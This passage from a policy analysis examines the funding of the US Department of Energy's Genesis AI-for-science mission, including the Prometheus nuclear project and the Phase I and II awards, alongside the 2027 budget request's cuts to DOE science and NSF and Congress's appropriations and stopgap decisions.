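One of the October projects closely resembles Gil's AlphaFold example. The University of California San Diego will lead an effort to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train AI models. RNA carries genetic instructions in cells and helps to control them, and its shape affects what it does. The team hopes eventually to help engineer hardier crops and useful microbes. The award would pay for the kind of slow data collection that made AlphaFold possible, so Genesis funds new data as well as the use of AI on old data. Unlike the founders of the protein archive, the San Diego team already plans to use its data for AI.

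Commonwealth Fusion Systems also won a Phase II award, to build a digital twin of its SPARC fusion demonstration device. A digital twin is a detailed computer model that runs alongside a real machine, and this one should let the company test ways of operating SPARC in simulation before trying them on the device. Because the award supports a demonstration device, it does little to address Mumgaard's complaint in April about commercial-scale plants.

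Phase I projects are smaller. Each team gets at most $750,000 and nine months, which is enough to test whether a method works but not to do much more. Idaho National Laboratory is working with three universities on GeoFinder AI, which will look for critical minerals in unconventional sources. According to AAU, an association of research universities, Carnegie Mellon University will develop tools for autonomous laboratories, in which robots and software run experiments with little human help.

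DOE's offices would probably have funded some of this research anyway in another form. The department's Biological and Environmental Research programme selected 58 of the July projects, which the Department of Energy (2026) linked to the programme's existing strengths in genomics, energy and the environment. Other projects, such as tools that prepare safety documents for reactor licences, are very different from the basic research at the centre of the dispute over NSF.

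### Who is paying for Prometheus

Prometheus is by far the largest project. Idaho National Laboratory leads it with three other national laboratories, four universities and more than 20 companies. The team wants to halve both the time it takes to deploy a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one. Its software will help engineers design reactors, prepare licensing documents, plan construction and detect faults during operation, with people supervising the work. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus*, the laboratory aims to have a first full version running by March 2027 and also to offer it through commercial cloud services.

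DOE chose the project for $60 million over three years, or $20 million a year, which is four times the upper estimate for a Phase II award. The award also exceeds the $16 million maximum in the federal grants listing. But DOE had told applicants in March that the bounds were "not strict limits", and in April it added that budgets could go above or below the range when appropriate.

Neither DOE nor the laboratory said which budget would fund Prometheus when they announced the award in July. The most likely source is the Office of Nuclear Energy, because it wrote the competition's nuclear topic and oversees Idaho National Laboratory. The only other participant DOE listed for that topic was the Office of Science's computing programme, which had offered to share the cost of promising projects in any area. DOE said that the 12 Phase II awards in October came through the Office of Science, but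 it did not say this about Prometheus.

If the Office of Nuclear Energy is paying for most of Prometheus, the project takes less from basic science than its size suggests, because that office mainly supports applied work on reactors and fuel. The project's stated aim is a "commercial-grade product" for industry. If the Office of Science is paying a large part, the same $60 million could have funded 80 to 120 Phase I awards.

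DOE had not secured the whole amount in July. The award is "subject to appropriations", according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026). Before this award, the project received other Genesis money as one of the small starter teams that ModCon funded for nine months.

Prometheus's partners have also promised more than $200 million in private support, over three times the federal award. Of this, companies have promised a little over $30 million in cash, and the rest is computers, software, data and other in-kind support. The laboratory's July announcement listed the $200 million next to $30 million in industry capital, as if the two were separate, but its project page shows that the larger sum includes the cash.

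A company that contributes at least $10 million in cash and other resources receives a seat on the board of the project's industry consortium, which helps set priorities. The reactor developer X-energy has pledged $10 million. Gil's argument that private capital can fill gaps in public funding looks fairly strong here, because these companies expect to use the product. Particle physics has no comparable industry that expects to use its results.

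### Adding up the awards

DOE gave no total for the July projects. Of the 297 projects, 13 are in Phase II (Prometheus and the 12 from October). If the other 284 are all in Phase I, they will cost between $142 million and $213 million, based on the award sizes.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 284 Phase I projects | $142 million | $213 million |
| 12 Phase II projects from October | $159 million | $159 million |
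| Prometheus | $60 million | $60 million |
| **Full cost** | **$361 million** | **$432 million** |
| Cost with only one year of Phase II | $215 million | $286 million |

The full cost is $67 million to $138 million more than the $293.76 million that DOE had available. DOE could still have stayed within that sum, because the Phase II figures cover three years and DOE said from the start that funding for later years would depend on Congress. If DOE pays for Phase II in equal yearly instalments, the first year costs $73 million, and counting only that year brings the competition within the original sum even at the high estimate. This suggests that DOE stayed within the sum but doesn't prove it, because DOE may have paid for some projects further in advance.

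On this reading, DOE has promised its Phase II teams about $146 million that Congress has not yet appropriated. The Phase I teams that advance in 2027 will need additional money. The October projects average just over $13 million each. Promoting 28 Phase I teams, or about one in ten, at that average would take roughly $370 million over three years, more than the entire first competition. DOE could reduce the bill by merging teams or promoting fewer. It has already warned Phase I teams that passing the review does not guarantee funding for their subject.

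## What the president's 2027 budget would cut and add

Later payments to the Genesis teams depend on money that Congress has yet to appropriate. In its fiscal 2027 budget proposal of 3 April 2026, the White House requested $7.14 billion for DOE's Office of Science, at least $1.1 billion less than in 2026, and about $4.0 billion for NSF, less than half of that agency's budget. It also requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE office to oversee Genesis. Congress has so far accepted little of this, but the request shows in detail which kinds of science the administration would protect or give up.

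### The Office of Science, division by division

DOE's total budget would rise by 10 per cent to $53.9 billion, because its nuclear weapons agency would gain $7.4 billion while civilian programmes would lose about $2.5 billion. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026) gives these figures for the Office of Science.

| Division | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and environmental research | $854 million | $396 million | −54% |
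| Basic energy sciences (mainly chemistry and materials) | $2,678 million | $2,146 million | −20% |
| High energy physics | $1,235 million | $1,120 million | −9% |
| Nuclear physics | $866 million | $791 million | −9% |
| Fusion | $806 million | $755 million | −6% |
| Computing | $1,116 million | $1,104 million | −1% |
| Isotopes | $170 million | $169 million | −1% |
| Buildings, security, staff and training | $674 million | $657 million | −3% |
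| **Total** | **$8,400 million** | **$7,139 million** | **−15%** |

Environmental science would bear most of the largest percentage cut. Earth and environmental research would lose $341 million, or 79 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). DOE would stop funding research on atmospheric and environmental systems and close the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, which collects long-term observations of clouds and sunlight. It would also end most of its data management in these fields and cut environmental modelling by 76 per cent, according to Zhang's *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026). The remaining modelling would focus on AI.

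DOE promises in the same request that Genesis will bring this division "unprecedented environmental predictive skill". That will be harder without the observations, because an AI model of the atmosphere is trained on measurements and scientists need new ones to check its predictions. DOE would keep its old records, and other agencies observe the atmosphere, but the White House also proposed to end funding for the research arm of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. This budget would end a long-running public data collection of the kind AlphaFold depended on.

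The division's biology programmes would lose another $133 million, nearly all of it from genomics. The same division selected 58 of the Genesis projects in July.

### Research would lose more than facilities

The summary tables make the cuts to researchers look smaller than they are. In most divisions, the Department of Energy (DOE) labels everything except construction as "research", including the cost of running large machines. In basic energy sciences, this "research" total would fall by 13 per cent. The detailed tables in DOE's *Basic Energy Sciences* list research and facilities separately. Materials research would fall by 37 per cent and chemistry and related research by 40 per cent, a combined loss of $341 million, while the division's X-ray sources, neutron sources and nanoscience centres would gain $48 million, or 3 per cent.

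Some fields in the division would lose most of their funding. Funding for photochemistry and biochemistry research would fall by 64 per cent, and funding for research on scattering techniques, which use X-rays and neutrons to study materials, would fall by 75 per cent. DOE calls its facilities an "unmatched source of data" for training AI under Genesis, but a neutron source produces useful data only when researchers bring it well-chosen samples, and DOE grants pay many of those researchers.

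Particle and nuclear physics show a similar pattern. In high energy physics, funding for research and operations would fall by 17 per cent, while construction funding would rise by $36 million. In nuclear physics, research and operations would also fall by 17 per cent, while building the Electron-Ion Collider at Brookhaven would get $45 million more. Part of the nuclear physics cut is because Brookhaven's previous collider stopped running in 2026 and costs less to maintain than to operate.

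Fusion is the main exception. Its research funding would grow by 7 per cent, and the cut would come from a 55 per cent reduction in the American contribution to ITER, the international reactor under construction in France. Excluding ITER, construction funding across the Office of Science would fall by less than 2 per cent, compared with at least 14 per cent for everything else.

The computing division would keep nearly all its money but spend it differently. Zhang found cuts to its mathematics and computer science research, and DOE said these would allow more investment in AI, quantum technology and supercomputing. The division would also pay for the American Science Cloud, a core part of the Genesis platform. DOE's longer documents include the cloud, but APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026), which was based on the White House's short version of the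 request, reported that it was left out.

### Why sources disagree on the size of the cut

Reports put the proposed cut to the Office of Science at either 13 or 15 per cent and its 2026 budget at $8.24 billion, $8.25 billion or $8.4 billion. All of these figures come from DOE or Congress.

| Baseline | What it is | Cut | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.24 billion | The 2025 appropriation | $1.101 billion | 13.4% |
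| $8.25 billion | The regular 2026 appropriation | $1.111 billion | 13.5% |
| $8.40 billion | The 2026 appropriation plus $150 million left over from a 2021 law | $1.261 billion | 15.0% |

The lowest baseline looks like a mistake. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives the decrease from 2026 as $1,101.2 million in its text but $1,111.2 million in its table. The $10 million difference equals the gap between the 2025 and 2026 appropriations, so the text probably uses the 2025 figure by mistake.

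The other two baselines differ because Congress added $150 million to the 2026 budget from the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. House Appropriations Committee Democrats counted that money when they announced $8.4 billion for 2026. All $150 million went to basic energy sciences, whose cut is 20 per cent with the extra money and 15 per cent without it. Zhang and the Congressional Research Service both used the smaller baseline for the total and the larger one for this division, so the division cuts in their accounts add up to more than the total cut.

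Sources differ by the same $150 million on how much the House bill for 2027 would increase funding for the Office of Science. The bill contains $8.525 billion for the office. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists this as an increase of $275 million, while *Washington Update*, a newsletter from the federation of biology societies FASEB, lists it as an increase of $125 million.

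For a researcher, $8.4 billion is the better baseline because it is what the Office of Science had available to spend in 2026. But the choice of baseline changes the result by less than two percentage points, much less than the choice of whether to include the new AI office.

### $1.2 billion from unspent hydrogen funds

DOE created the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in November 2025, but Congress gave it no money for 2026. The office would oversee Genesis and coordinate AI and quantum work across the department. In April, the heads of two Office of Science divisions, including Bindu Nair, who runs basic energy sciences, were still leading key parts of the mission.

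The $1.2 billion would come from uncommitted money in the 2021 infrastructure law for hydrogen hubs, which are regional networks of hydrogen producers and users. The administration wanted to spend another $3.5 billion of that money on power plants and transmission lines, according to the Business Council for Sustainable Energy. DOE left both sums out of its $53.9 billion total because an earlier Congress had already appropriated them, but it still needed the current Congress to approve the new uses.

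According to Zhang, the money would support three AI supercomputers named Lux, Equinox and Solstice. Lux belongs to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and the other two to Argonne, near Chicago. The laboratories had already announced that Lux and Equinox would arrive in 2026, before money from this request could be available. Another summary, *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*, gives the number of machines as seven, while DOE refers only to "multiple AI supercomputers".

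It is unclear what share of the $1.2 billion would buy computers. DOE's *Budget in Brief* lists the money as paying to run the new machines, upgrade the laboratories' infrastructure and support early work on quantum computing. The department's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum* adds the "acquisition of supercomputers". Neither document gives a breakdown. A table that should show where DOE would spend the money assigns all of it to headquarters in Washington.

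The Department of Energy's AI budget would rise by 122 per cent to $1.97 billion, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, and the new office accounts for all of that growth. Without the office, the budget would be about $770 million, some $120 million less than the year before. That decline may only reflect missing data, because the department's *Crosscuts* lists $117.5 million in 2025 for ARPA-E, its agency for high-risk energy research, but no figure for 2027. The department's existing AI programmes would probably stay about level.

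### Is DOE science cut or nearly level?

Adding the $1.2 billion for supercomputers to the Office of Science's $7.14 billion gives $8.34 billion, which is 1 per cent more than the regular 2026 appropriation and 1 per cent less than the $8.4 billion that includes the extra infrastructure money. DOE also combines these amounts in its own budget and, after including $10 million for a new fusion office, reports $8.35 billion for science, an increase of 1 per cent. The House Science Committee calculated that all the offices under Gil would together gain $116 million.

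So Gil's budget was growing even though the administration wanted to cut DOE funding for chemistry by 40 per cent.

The $1.2 billion for the new AI office would come from the hydrogen hubs, although the House committee's staff also wrote that the administration had "reallocated" it from the Office of Science. That conclusion is easy to draw because the cut to the Office of Science is nearly equal to the new office's funding. Congress could therefore reject the AI office without freeing money for research grants, or restore the grants without cutting money for the supercomputers.

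If Congress had accepted the whole request, DOE would have had $8.34 billion for science and computing in 2027. In 2028, the one-time hydrogen money would be gone, and the Office of Science would start its next budget negotiation from $7.14 billion. DOE would then need new money each year for the supercomputers' electricity and staff, and the research programmes would be the obvious place to look for it.

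One-time money works well for buying a computer, which lasts for several years, and Gil's complaint about the shortage of AI computing seems justified. But one-time money is a poor way to pay for research groups. A doctoral student needs support for five or six years, and a professor who loses a grant can't keep a laboratory together until more money arrives. Even if DOE gave the entire $1.2 billion to the chemistry and materials programmes, the money would cover their $341 million annual loss for only three and a half years.

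### What NSF would lose

The National Science Foundation (NSF) would lose far more, with no comparable addition. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the agency asks for $3.96 billion in regular funding, down 54.7 per cent from $8.75 billion in 2026. Political Science Now's *A Review and Analysis of the FY2027 President's Budget Request* puts the cut to the account that pays for research grants at 52.5 per cent.

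The agency also asks for $900 million outside the yearly appropriations process to build an icebreaker for Antarctic research. Counting that money would reduce the cut to 44 per cent, but the ship would do little for computer scientists.

The administration would cut funding for NSF's two top priorities, AI and quantum technology. AI funding would fall by 32 per cent from its 2025 level, to $655 million, and quantum funding by 37 per cent, to $231 million (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*). The AI cut of roughly $310 million a year is slightly more than the $293 million DOE offered in its whole Genesis competition.

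AI would still take a larger share of NSF's reduced budget, about 17 per cent compared with roughly 11 per cent before, at the expense of other fields. Compared with 2025, the directorate for computer science would lose 63 per cent of its funding, mathematics and the physical sciences 67 per cent, biology 72 per cent and engineering 75 per cent. Since the computer science directorate does much of NSF's AI work, its other subjects would presumably lose more than 63 per cent. Universities have few other sources of money for some of these subjects, because NSF is a major federal funder of academic mathematics and computer science, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* explains.

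NSF expected to award 2,100 research grants in 2027, down from 5,800 in 2025, though the average grant would be 14 per cent larger. The number of people it supports directly would fall from over 305,000 to around 94,000, according to the Ecological Society of America (2026). That count includes schoolteachers and pupils, so it overstates the number of working scientists who would lose support. Funding for NSF's main fellowship for graduate students would fall by 43 per cent to $247 million, and NSF would ask companies to share the cost in return for research apprenticeships.

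NSF also promises to support Genesis by paying for automated experiments and very large datasets that AI systems can use. Its overview doesn't list a cost for this work. The agency would have less than half its current budget, so it would have to take the money from other research or relabel projects it already planned to fund.

### NIST, NASA science and NIH

Three other science agencies would also lose money. The percentages vary between sources, partly because the White House generally compared its request with 2025 spending. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) explains that it did so because Congress had only recently finished the 2026 budget. The main figures below come from APS News.

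| Agency | Proposed cut | Other figures in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 28%, to $853 million | 54%, counting $662 million that Congress placed in NIST's 2026 budget for unrelated local projects |
| NASA's science programmes | 47%, to about $3.8 billion | 42% |
| NIH | 10% | 12% or 13% |

The White House used the larger figure for NIST, which made the proposed cut look almost twice as deep as it was. *The President's FY27 Budget Request*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the lower figure for NASA science but doesn't explain its baseline. For NIH, the 12 per cent figure comes from George Mason University and the 13 per cent one from Scientific American's *Trump administration proposes massive budget cuts to science*.

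The cut to NASA would affect Genesis most directly, because the agency has promised the mission its telescope and spacecraft data. The request would end more than 40 NASA projects, which would slow the supply of new data but leave the existing archive in place.

### The administration's reasons and the critics' answers

The administration mainly argues that it is concentrating money on the most important fields. The White House said its plan "eliminates funding for climate change and Green New Scam research" while keeping the country competitive in AI, quantum technology and fusion. DOE said its cuts in biology and environmental science were to "lower priority efforts". NSF said it was choosing its investments in "a constrained fiscal environment".

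The White House justified cutting ITER funding by calling the project "overbudget", and wanted to redirect the savings to American fusion projects. The complaint has some basis, since ITER does not expect to begin full operations until 2039, four years later than planned. DOE would end a programme for institutions that mainly serve minority students, which it called discriminatory. It would also restrict spending on journal subscriptions and publishing fees, arguing that taxpayers were paying for the same research three times.

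The budget fits these priorities better at DOE than at NSF. The request would protect fusion research and greatly expand AI computing at DOE, but would cut NSF's AI and quantum programmes by about a third. In the budget article, which Scientific American republished from Nature, Alessandra Zimmermann, who follows science budgets at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, said the administration planned to increase applied research on AI and quantum technology at the defence and energy departments. The corresponding cuts at NSF would fall on basic research. This choice makes sense if the basic ideas behind AI are mostly in place and the remaining work is to apply them. Ramzanali objected in April that nobody can know this in advance.

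The administration was also partly responsible for the "constrained fiscal environment". It asked for a 44 per cent increase in military spending, to $1.5 trillion. At DOE, the proposed increase for the nuclear weapons agency was more than six times the proposed cut to the Office of Science. A general shortage of money therefore does not explain the cuts, although a government may reasonably decide that it needs weapons more than scientific research.

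Critics argued that research can't survive such interruptions. "We cannot cut the pipeline and expect the output to continue," Leigh Stearns, a glaciologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Nature. The Ecological Society of America objected to the closure of NSF's social science directorate, saying that the directorate's research is central to developing AI. AAU wanted more money for the Office of Science, arguing that China might overtake the United States in total research spending in 2026. Many of these critics represent people who depend on federal grants, so their opposition was predictable. Their claims about the size of the cuts hold up because the numbers come from the agencies' own budgets, but their predictions about lost leadership are harder to check.

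On 22 July, Kratsios presented a report to Congress on a "new golden age" of science. The report names Genesis as a federal priority but does not mention the 2027 cuts, according to Eos, a magazine for earth and space scientists. Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist who served on NSF's board until the administration dissolved it, said the plan would speed up technology development while "underinvesting in the fundamental research" behind it. Colette Delawalla, the founder of Stand Up for Science, said AI is valuable for some scientific work but would never replace research that starts from curiosity.

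Kratsios and OMB director Russell Vought also recommended priorities for the 2028 budget, including chemistry, materials science, mathematics, computer science, engineering and biology. Three months earlier, the White House had asked Congress to cut DOE's chemistry and materials research by more than a third, and NSF's programmes in the other four fields by between 63 and 75 per cent.

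## What Congress has decided and proposed

Congress turned down a very similar request a year earlier. For fiscal 2026, the administration sought $7.09 billion for the Office of Science, 14 per cent less than in 2025, and a deep cut to NSF. Congress gave the Office of Science $8.4 billion and NSF $8.75 billion. By 8 December 2026, Congress had not passed a full-year fiscal 2027 budget for either. Both chambers' appropriations committees have rejected the deepest cuts, but the House committee would still cut NSF's budget by a fifth, and neither committee would fund the $1.2 billion AI and quantum office.

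### How Congress handled the 2026 request

The House and Senate proposed similar funding for DOE science. By December 2025, the House had proposed $8.4 billion for the Office of Science and the Senate $8.25 billion, according to a comparison by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Congress then appropriated the Senate's $8.25 billion and added the $150 million from the 2021 infrastructure law, which brought the total to the House's $8.4 billion.

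NSF did slightly worse, receiving $8.75 billion. AAU counted this as a 3 per cent cut, implying a 2025 budget of about $9 billion. Other accounts put the 2025 budget at about $8.8 billion, which would make the cut less than 1 per cent. Either figure is far smaller than the cut the White House wanted. Congress did accept some reductions elsewhere, including a 24 per cent cut to ARPA-E.

The House passed both budgets in a package of three bills on 8 January 2026, by 397 votes to 28. The Senate passed the package a week later, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). Trump signed it on 23 January, nearly four months into the fiscal year and after a 43-day government shutdown, the longest in American history. Researchers kept most of their funding for 2026, but the delay left agencies less time than usual to award it.

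Congress had also refused to end DOE's research on atmospheric and environmental systems or to close the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility. The Congressional Research Service points out that the White House proposed both again ten weeks after Trump signed the law. Congress's refusal lasts only one year, and people who work at the facility have now spent two budget cycles waiting to learn whether it will close.

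DOE paid for the Genesis Mission's first competition partly with 2026 money. The 2026 law kept basic research funding nearly level in the year the mission began, so an enacted budget cut can't explain any early trouble with the mission, though what the agencies did with their appropriations is a separate question.

### The bills for 2027

The committees' plans for 2027 are well above the president's request, except for the AI and quantum office. The percentages for the Office of Science are relative to its 2026 budget of $8.4 billion.

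| Budget | Proposal for 2027 | Amount | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | President's request | $7.14 billion | −15% |
| Office of Science | House bill | $8.53 billion | +1.5% |
| AI and quantum office | President's request | $1.2 billion | New |
| AI and quantum office | House bill | None | None |
| AI and quantum office | Senate draft | None | None |
| NSF | President's request | $3.96 billion | −55% |
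| NSF | House bill | $7.0 billion | −20% |
| NSF | Senate draft | $8.83 billion | +1% |

House Republicans published their energy and water bill on 14 May. Picon (2026) wrote in *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* that it would make DOE "more focused on nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and computing than ever before". The bill contains no money for wind and solar research, as the president wanted. But the committee kept most of the funding for the environmental and biological research division, which would get $800 million, compared with $854 million in 2026 and $396 million in the president's request. The committee also rejected the president's proposed cut to ITER.

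The House committee paid for this mainly by giving less to nuclear weapons than the president requested. Its bill would spend $62.5 billion on energy and water agencies, almost exactly what he asked for. But DOE's nuclear weapons agency would gain about $1.7 billion instead of the $7.4 billion he wanted, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee therefore restored DOE's science budget without spending more overall, which weakens the administration's argument that a tight budget made the cuts necessary.

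The House bill would give Gil slightly more money than the president's plan. The president requested $8.34 billion for the Office of Science and the new AI office together, while the House bill has $8.53 billion for the Office of Science alone. Gil would lose the large one-time sum for supercomputers, but his research programmes would start the next year's negotiations from a much higher level of funding. That may well be better for a ten-year mission that depends on trained researchers.

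Under the House bill, science funding would also rise while funding for DOE's other civilian work fell. Taxpayers for Common Sense calculated in *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill* that DOE's energy programmes, which include science, had $16.6 billion available in 2026, including transfers from the infrastructure law. They would have $15.7 billion under the bill.

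NSF fared much worse in a different House bill, which would cut its funding by $1.75 billion, about six times the whole Genesis competition. House appropriators also left NSF more freedom in how to apply the cut. They did not address the proposed closure of its social science directorate, and they accepted a plan to merge its education programmes into the main research account, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation.

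The Senate Appropriations Committee did not publish its drafts for DOE and NSF until 12 November, "ending a long delay on science agency budgets" (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). NSF would gain about $80 million, which is probably a small cut after inflation. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supports research on AI and quantum technology but also wants NSF to continue its core research and develop the scientific workforce. This is close to the mixed portfolio that Ramzanali argued for in April.

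The House and Senate are $1.83 billion apart on NSF funding. If they split the difference, the agency's budget would fall by almost 10 per cent. The final figure seems more likely to be closer to the Senate's, because the Stand Up for Science Foundation found that the Senate drafts keep most civilian research accounts close to 2026 levels, and that the previous year's negotiations produced a similar result.

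But science funding competes with many other requests. On the day the Senate drafts came out, OMB director Russell Vought and the transportation secretary asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernise air traffic control. Five days later, after a nationwide halt to departures, the request had grown to $50.1 billion, more than five times NSF's annual budget.

### What the committees want from Genesis

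The House Appropriations Committee lists Genesis among the AI and computing efforts that its bill would support. The committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cole of Oklahoma, praised the bill's "support for the White House's Genesis Mission" when his colleagues took it up in May, as FASEB reported. But the committee also asked DOE for more detail on the programme's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

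The House's support comes with little new money. The Office of Science would get only $125 million more than its total 2026 funding. Because its environmental and biological division would lose $54 million, the rest of the office could gain up to $179 million. Expanding Genesis within the office by more than that would require taking money from other research there.

Senators proposed a firmer limit in a draft that would cap Genesis-related work in three DOE offices at about $467.8 million, as Wilkinson reported in November. The cap is about 60 per cent higher than the budget of the mission's first competition, so the mission could still grow. Continuing the existing Phase II projects for another year and promoting one in ten Phase I teams would together cost roughly $190 million a year. Both would fit under the cap if the three offices pay for them, but DOE also has to run the mission's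 cloud system, build its AI models and hold a second competition.

The House request for cost details and the Senate cap would both help Congress control a mission that has no budget line of its own. Members could use the cost details to follow the mission's growth. The cap would stop that growth at a fixed point, even if DOE found more good projects.

### What the stopgap law allows

None of these figures is law. House and Senate leaders expected to miss the 1 October deadline and began work on a stopgap funding bill in July, hoping to avoid another shutdown. The House passed its first version by 220 votes to 205, mostly along party lines. Smith (2026) reports in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that the Senate rewrote the bill with support from both parties and the House accepted the changes on 1 September, a month before the deadline. By then the House had passed only three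 of the 12 full-year bills, and the Senate committee had not finished any.

| Measure | Status on 8 December 2026 | What it means for DOE science and NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriations | Law since 23 January 2026 | $8.4 billion and $8.75 billion |
| Stopgap for fiscal 2027 | Law until 11 December 2026 | Funding continues at about the 2026 rate |
| Extension of the stopgap | Proposed | The same rate until 19 March 2027 |
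| House bills for 2027 | Approved in committee, not law | No effect yet |
| Senate bills for 2027 | Committee drafts, not law | No effect yet |
| President's request for 2027 | Proposal | No effect on appropriations |

The stopgap covers 72 days, from 1 October to 11 December. That is about a fifth of the year, so NSF could commit around $1.7 billion and the Office of Science around $1.6 billion. These are upper limits, because OMB still controls the release of the money and agencies sign many of their grants later in the year.

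The usual ban on new projects affects some parts of Genesis more than others. The AI and quantum office received nothing in 2026, so its rate under the stopgap is zero. DOE also can't use the $1.2 billion of hydrogen money without Congress's approval. The teams DOE already funded can continue their work. The second competition, planned for fiscal 2027, is harder to classify. DOE could describe it as a continuation of work that its research accounts funded in 2026, but it would be committing to new teams without knowing its budget for the year.

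Congress can write exceptions into stopgap funding for its high priorities. On 8 December, Cole proposed extending the stopgap to 19 March 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which contains the proposal, would provide about $22 billion at an annual rate for submarines and aircraft carriers on top of the Navy's regular stopgap funding. It would also let NASA redirect some of its money to exploring the Moon.

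Cole's measure contains two full-year budgets, one for Congress and one for military construction and veterans, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). It would leave DOE and NSF on the stopgap. The Congress elected in November, which takes office in January, would then decide their 2027 budgets. Bills that have not become law expire with the old Congress, so the new one would have to introduce its own, although negotiators could reuse the same figures.

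An extension would help protect NSF from the 55 per cent cut the president requested. By 19 March, 170 days into the fiscal year, NSF would have had about $4.1 billion to commit at the 2026 rate, slightly more than the president requested for the entire year. Congress would then find it very hard to impose the full cut.

But a long stopgap also gives agencies a reason to delay spending. Suppose NSF commits the whole $4.1 billion by March and Congress then settles on the House's $7 billion. The agency would have $2.9 billion for the remaining 195 days, and its daily spending would have to fall abruptly by more than a third. To avoid that, a careful manager will sign fewer grants in the autumn and winter. Researchers then wait longer for their money even though Congress hasn't cut anything, and even if nobody at the agency wants to withhold it.

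### Writing Genesis into law

Gil wants a law because the executive order may not outlast Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029, almost seven years before the mission's ten-year goal is due. His plans have also grown to include an "Internet of Science", which he described to Zhang in November. Scientists will hesitate to rebuild their work around a shared system that might not outlast one administration.

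To give Genesis that security, Gil needs an authorisation, a law that creates a programme, sets its purpose and often recommends how much to spend on it. Supportive language in a spending bill would not be enough, because Congress normally has to renew appropriations every year. An authorisation doesn't supply money, so Genesis could become permanent in law and still be short of funds, as many federal programmes are.

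Revoking the order would not repeal the section of the July 2025 tax and spending law that funds the American Science Cloud and the mission's AI models. But that section provided a one-time $150 million, so future Congresses would have to fund the system to keep it running.

Republicans passed that law through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes there, so a law creating Genesis would need Democratic support. The parties split sharply over research funding at the July hearing, so Democrats who support AI for science could reasonably ask for protection of other research in return for their votes.

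Congress could also use such a law to define the mission's productivity target, choose a starting year and decide who settles disagreements between DOE and the other agencies. Gil might not welcome a clear definition, since it would make it easier to show that the mission had failed.

### Clauses against delay and redirection

A Senate committee also wrote clauses meant to make agencies spend research money as Congress intends. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, the clauses respond to growing concern in Congress that agencies had delayed, redirected or failed to spend funds. Republicans control the committee, so the concern does not come only from the president's opponents.

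Most of the clauses concern NSF. Senators rejected the closure of the social science directorate and objected that the administration had ignored earlier limits on cuts to individual directorates. Without such limits, NSF could keep its total budget unchanged while moving money out of a field the White House dislikes. Senators also expressed alarm at the dismissal of the entire National Science Board, which oversees the agency, and kept the board's $5 million budget.

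Another clause would require NSF to publish its funding opportunities on time. Reviewers need months to judge proposals, so if NSF opens a competition late, it may be unable to sign the grants before the fiscal year ends on 30 September. Under the clause, NSF could still open competitions on time and then make few awards.

Senators also want agencies to keep paying universities' indirect costs, such as laboratory buildings and administration, at the rates negotiated in fiscal 2024. An agency pays these costs as a percentage on top of the cost of the research itself, so if it lowered the percentage, a university would receive less for the same project even if Congress had not cut the budget. The 2026 law already bars DOE, NSF, NASA and the Commerce Department from using that year's money "to develop, modify, or implement changes" to these rates, according to AAU.

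The Senate's full-year bills would neither repeal OMB's proposed grant rules nor continue the pause on them that Congress wrote into the stopgap. If Congress passed the bills as drafted, universities would have a secure budget but would no longer be protected against political review of grants. Fixed overhead rates would limit one part of what OMB could do, but the rest could go ahead.

Senators put several of the most important NSF clauses, including the requirement to open competitions on time, in the statement that accompanies the bill. This weakens the clauses because such statements are not normally binding. Senators were already complaining that the administration had disregarded earlier instructions. For law enforcement grants, the same committee wrote a requirement for "timely, orderly, and predictable" distribution into the bill itself.

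Congress has stronger tools. Cole's December proposal would let DOE use special spending authority for certain nuclear weapons projects only if the Energy Secretary and the OMB director each notify the appropriations committees at least three days beforehand. A similar rule for research would warn Congress before DOE moved money from, say, chemistry to Genesis. The closest provision in the Senate drafts is the cap on the mission, which would limit how much DOE could move but would not require it to say which research the money came from.

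## Whether Genesis is taking money from other research

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave DOE's nuclear physics programme the largest budget in its history. By the end of March, nuclear physicists had learned that most of their research budgets would probably shrink by a third, and leaders of their professional society partly blamed Genesis. Gil denies that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. DOE's documents confirm that Genesis used existing money, but they don't support the largest estimates of how much. The cost of running big machines probably explains some of the cuts to nuclear physics research. At NSF, the fall in new grants is better documented, though AI accounts for only part of it.

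### How grants can shrink while a budget grows

The Office of Science divides its appropriation among programmes such as fusion and nuclear physics. Most of a programme's money is committed before the year begins, because accelerators need electricity and operators, construction contracts run for years, and research grants often last three years. A manager who needs money quickly will usually take it from grants that are about to expire.

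Suppose a programme has $100 million and divides it in roughly the same proportions as the nuclear physics programme does. Its research grants cost $24 million a year and last three years, so grants worth $8 million a year come up for renewal each year. Congress then raises the budget to $105 million, but facilities and construction need $7 million more. The department also wants to put the equivalent of a tenth of the old research budget into a new AI mission.

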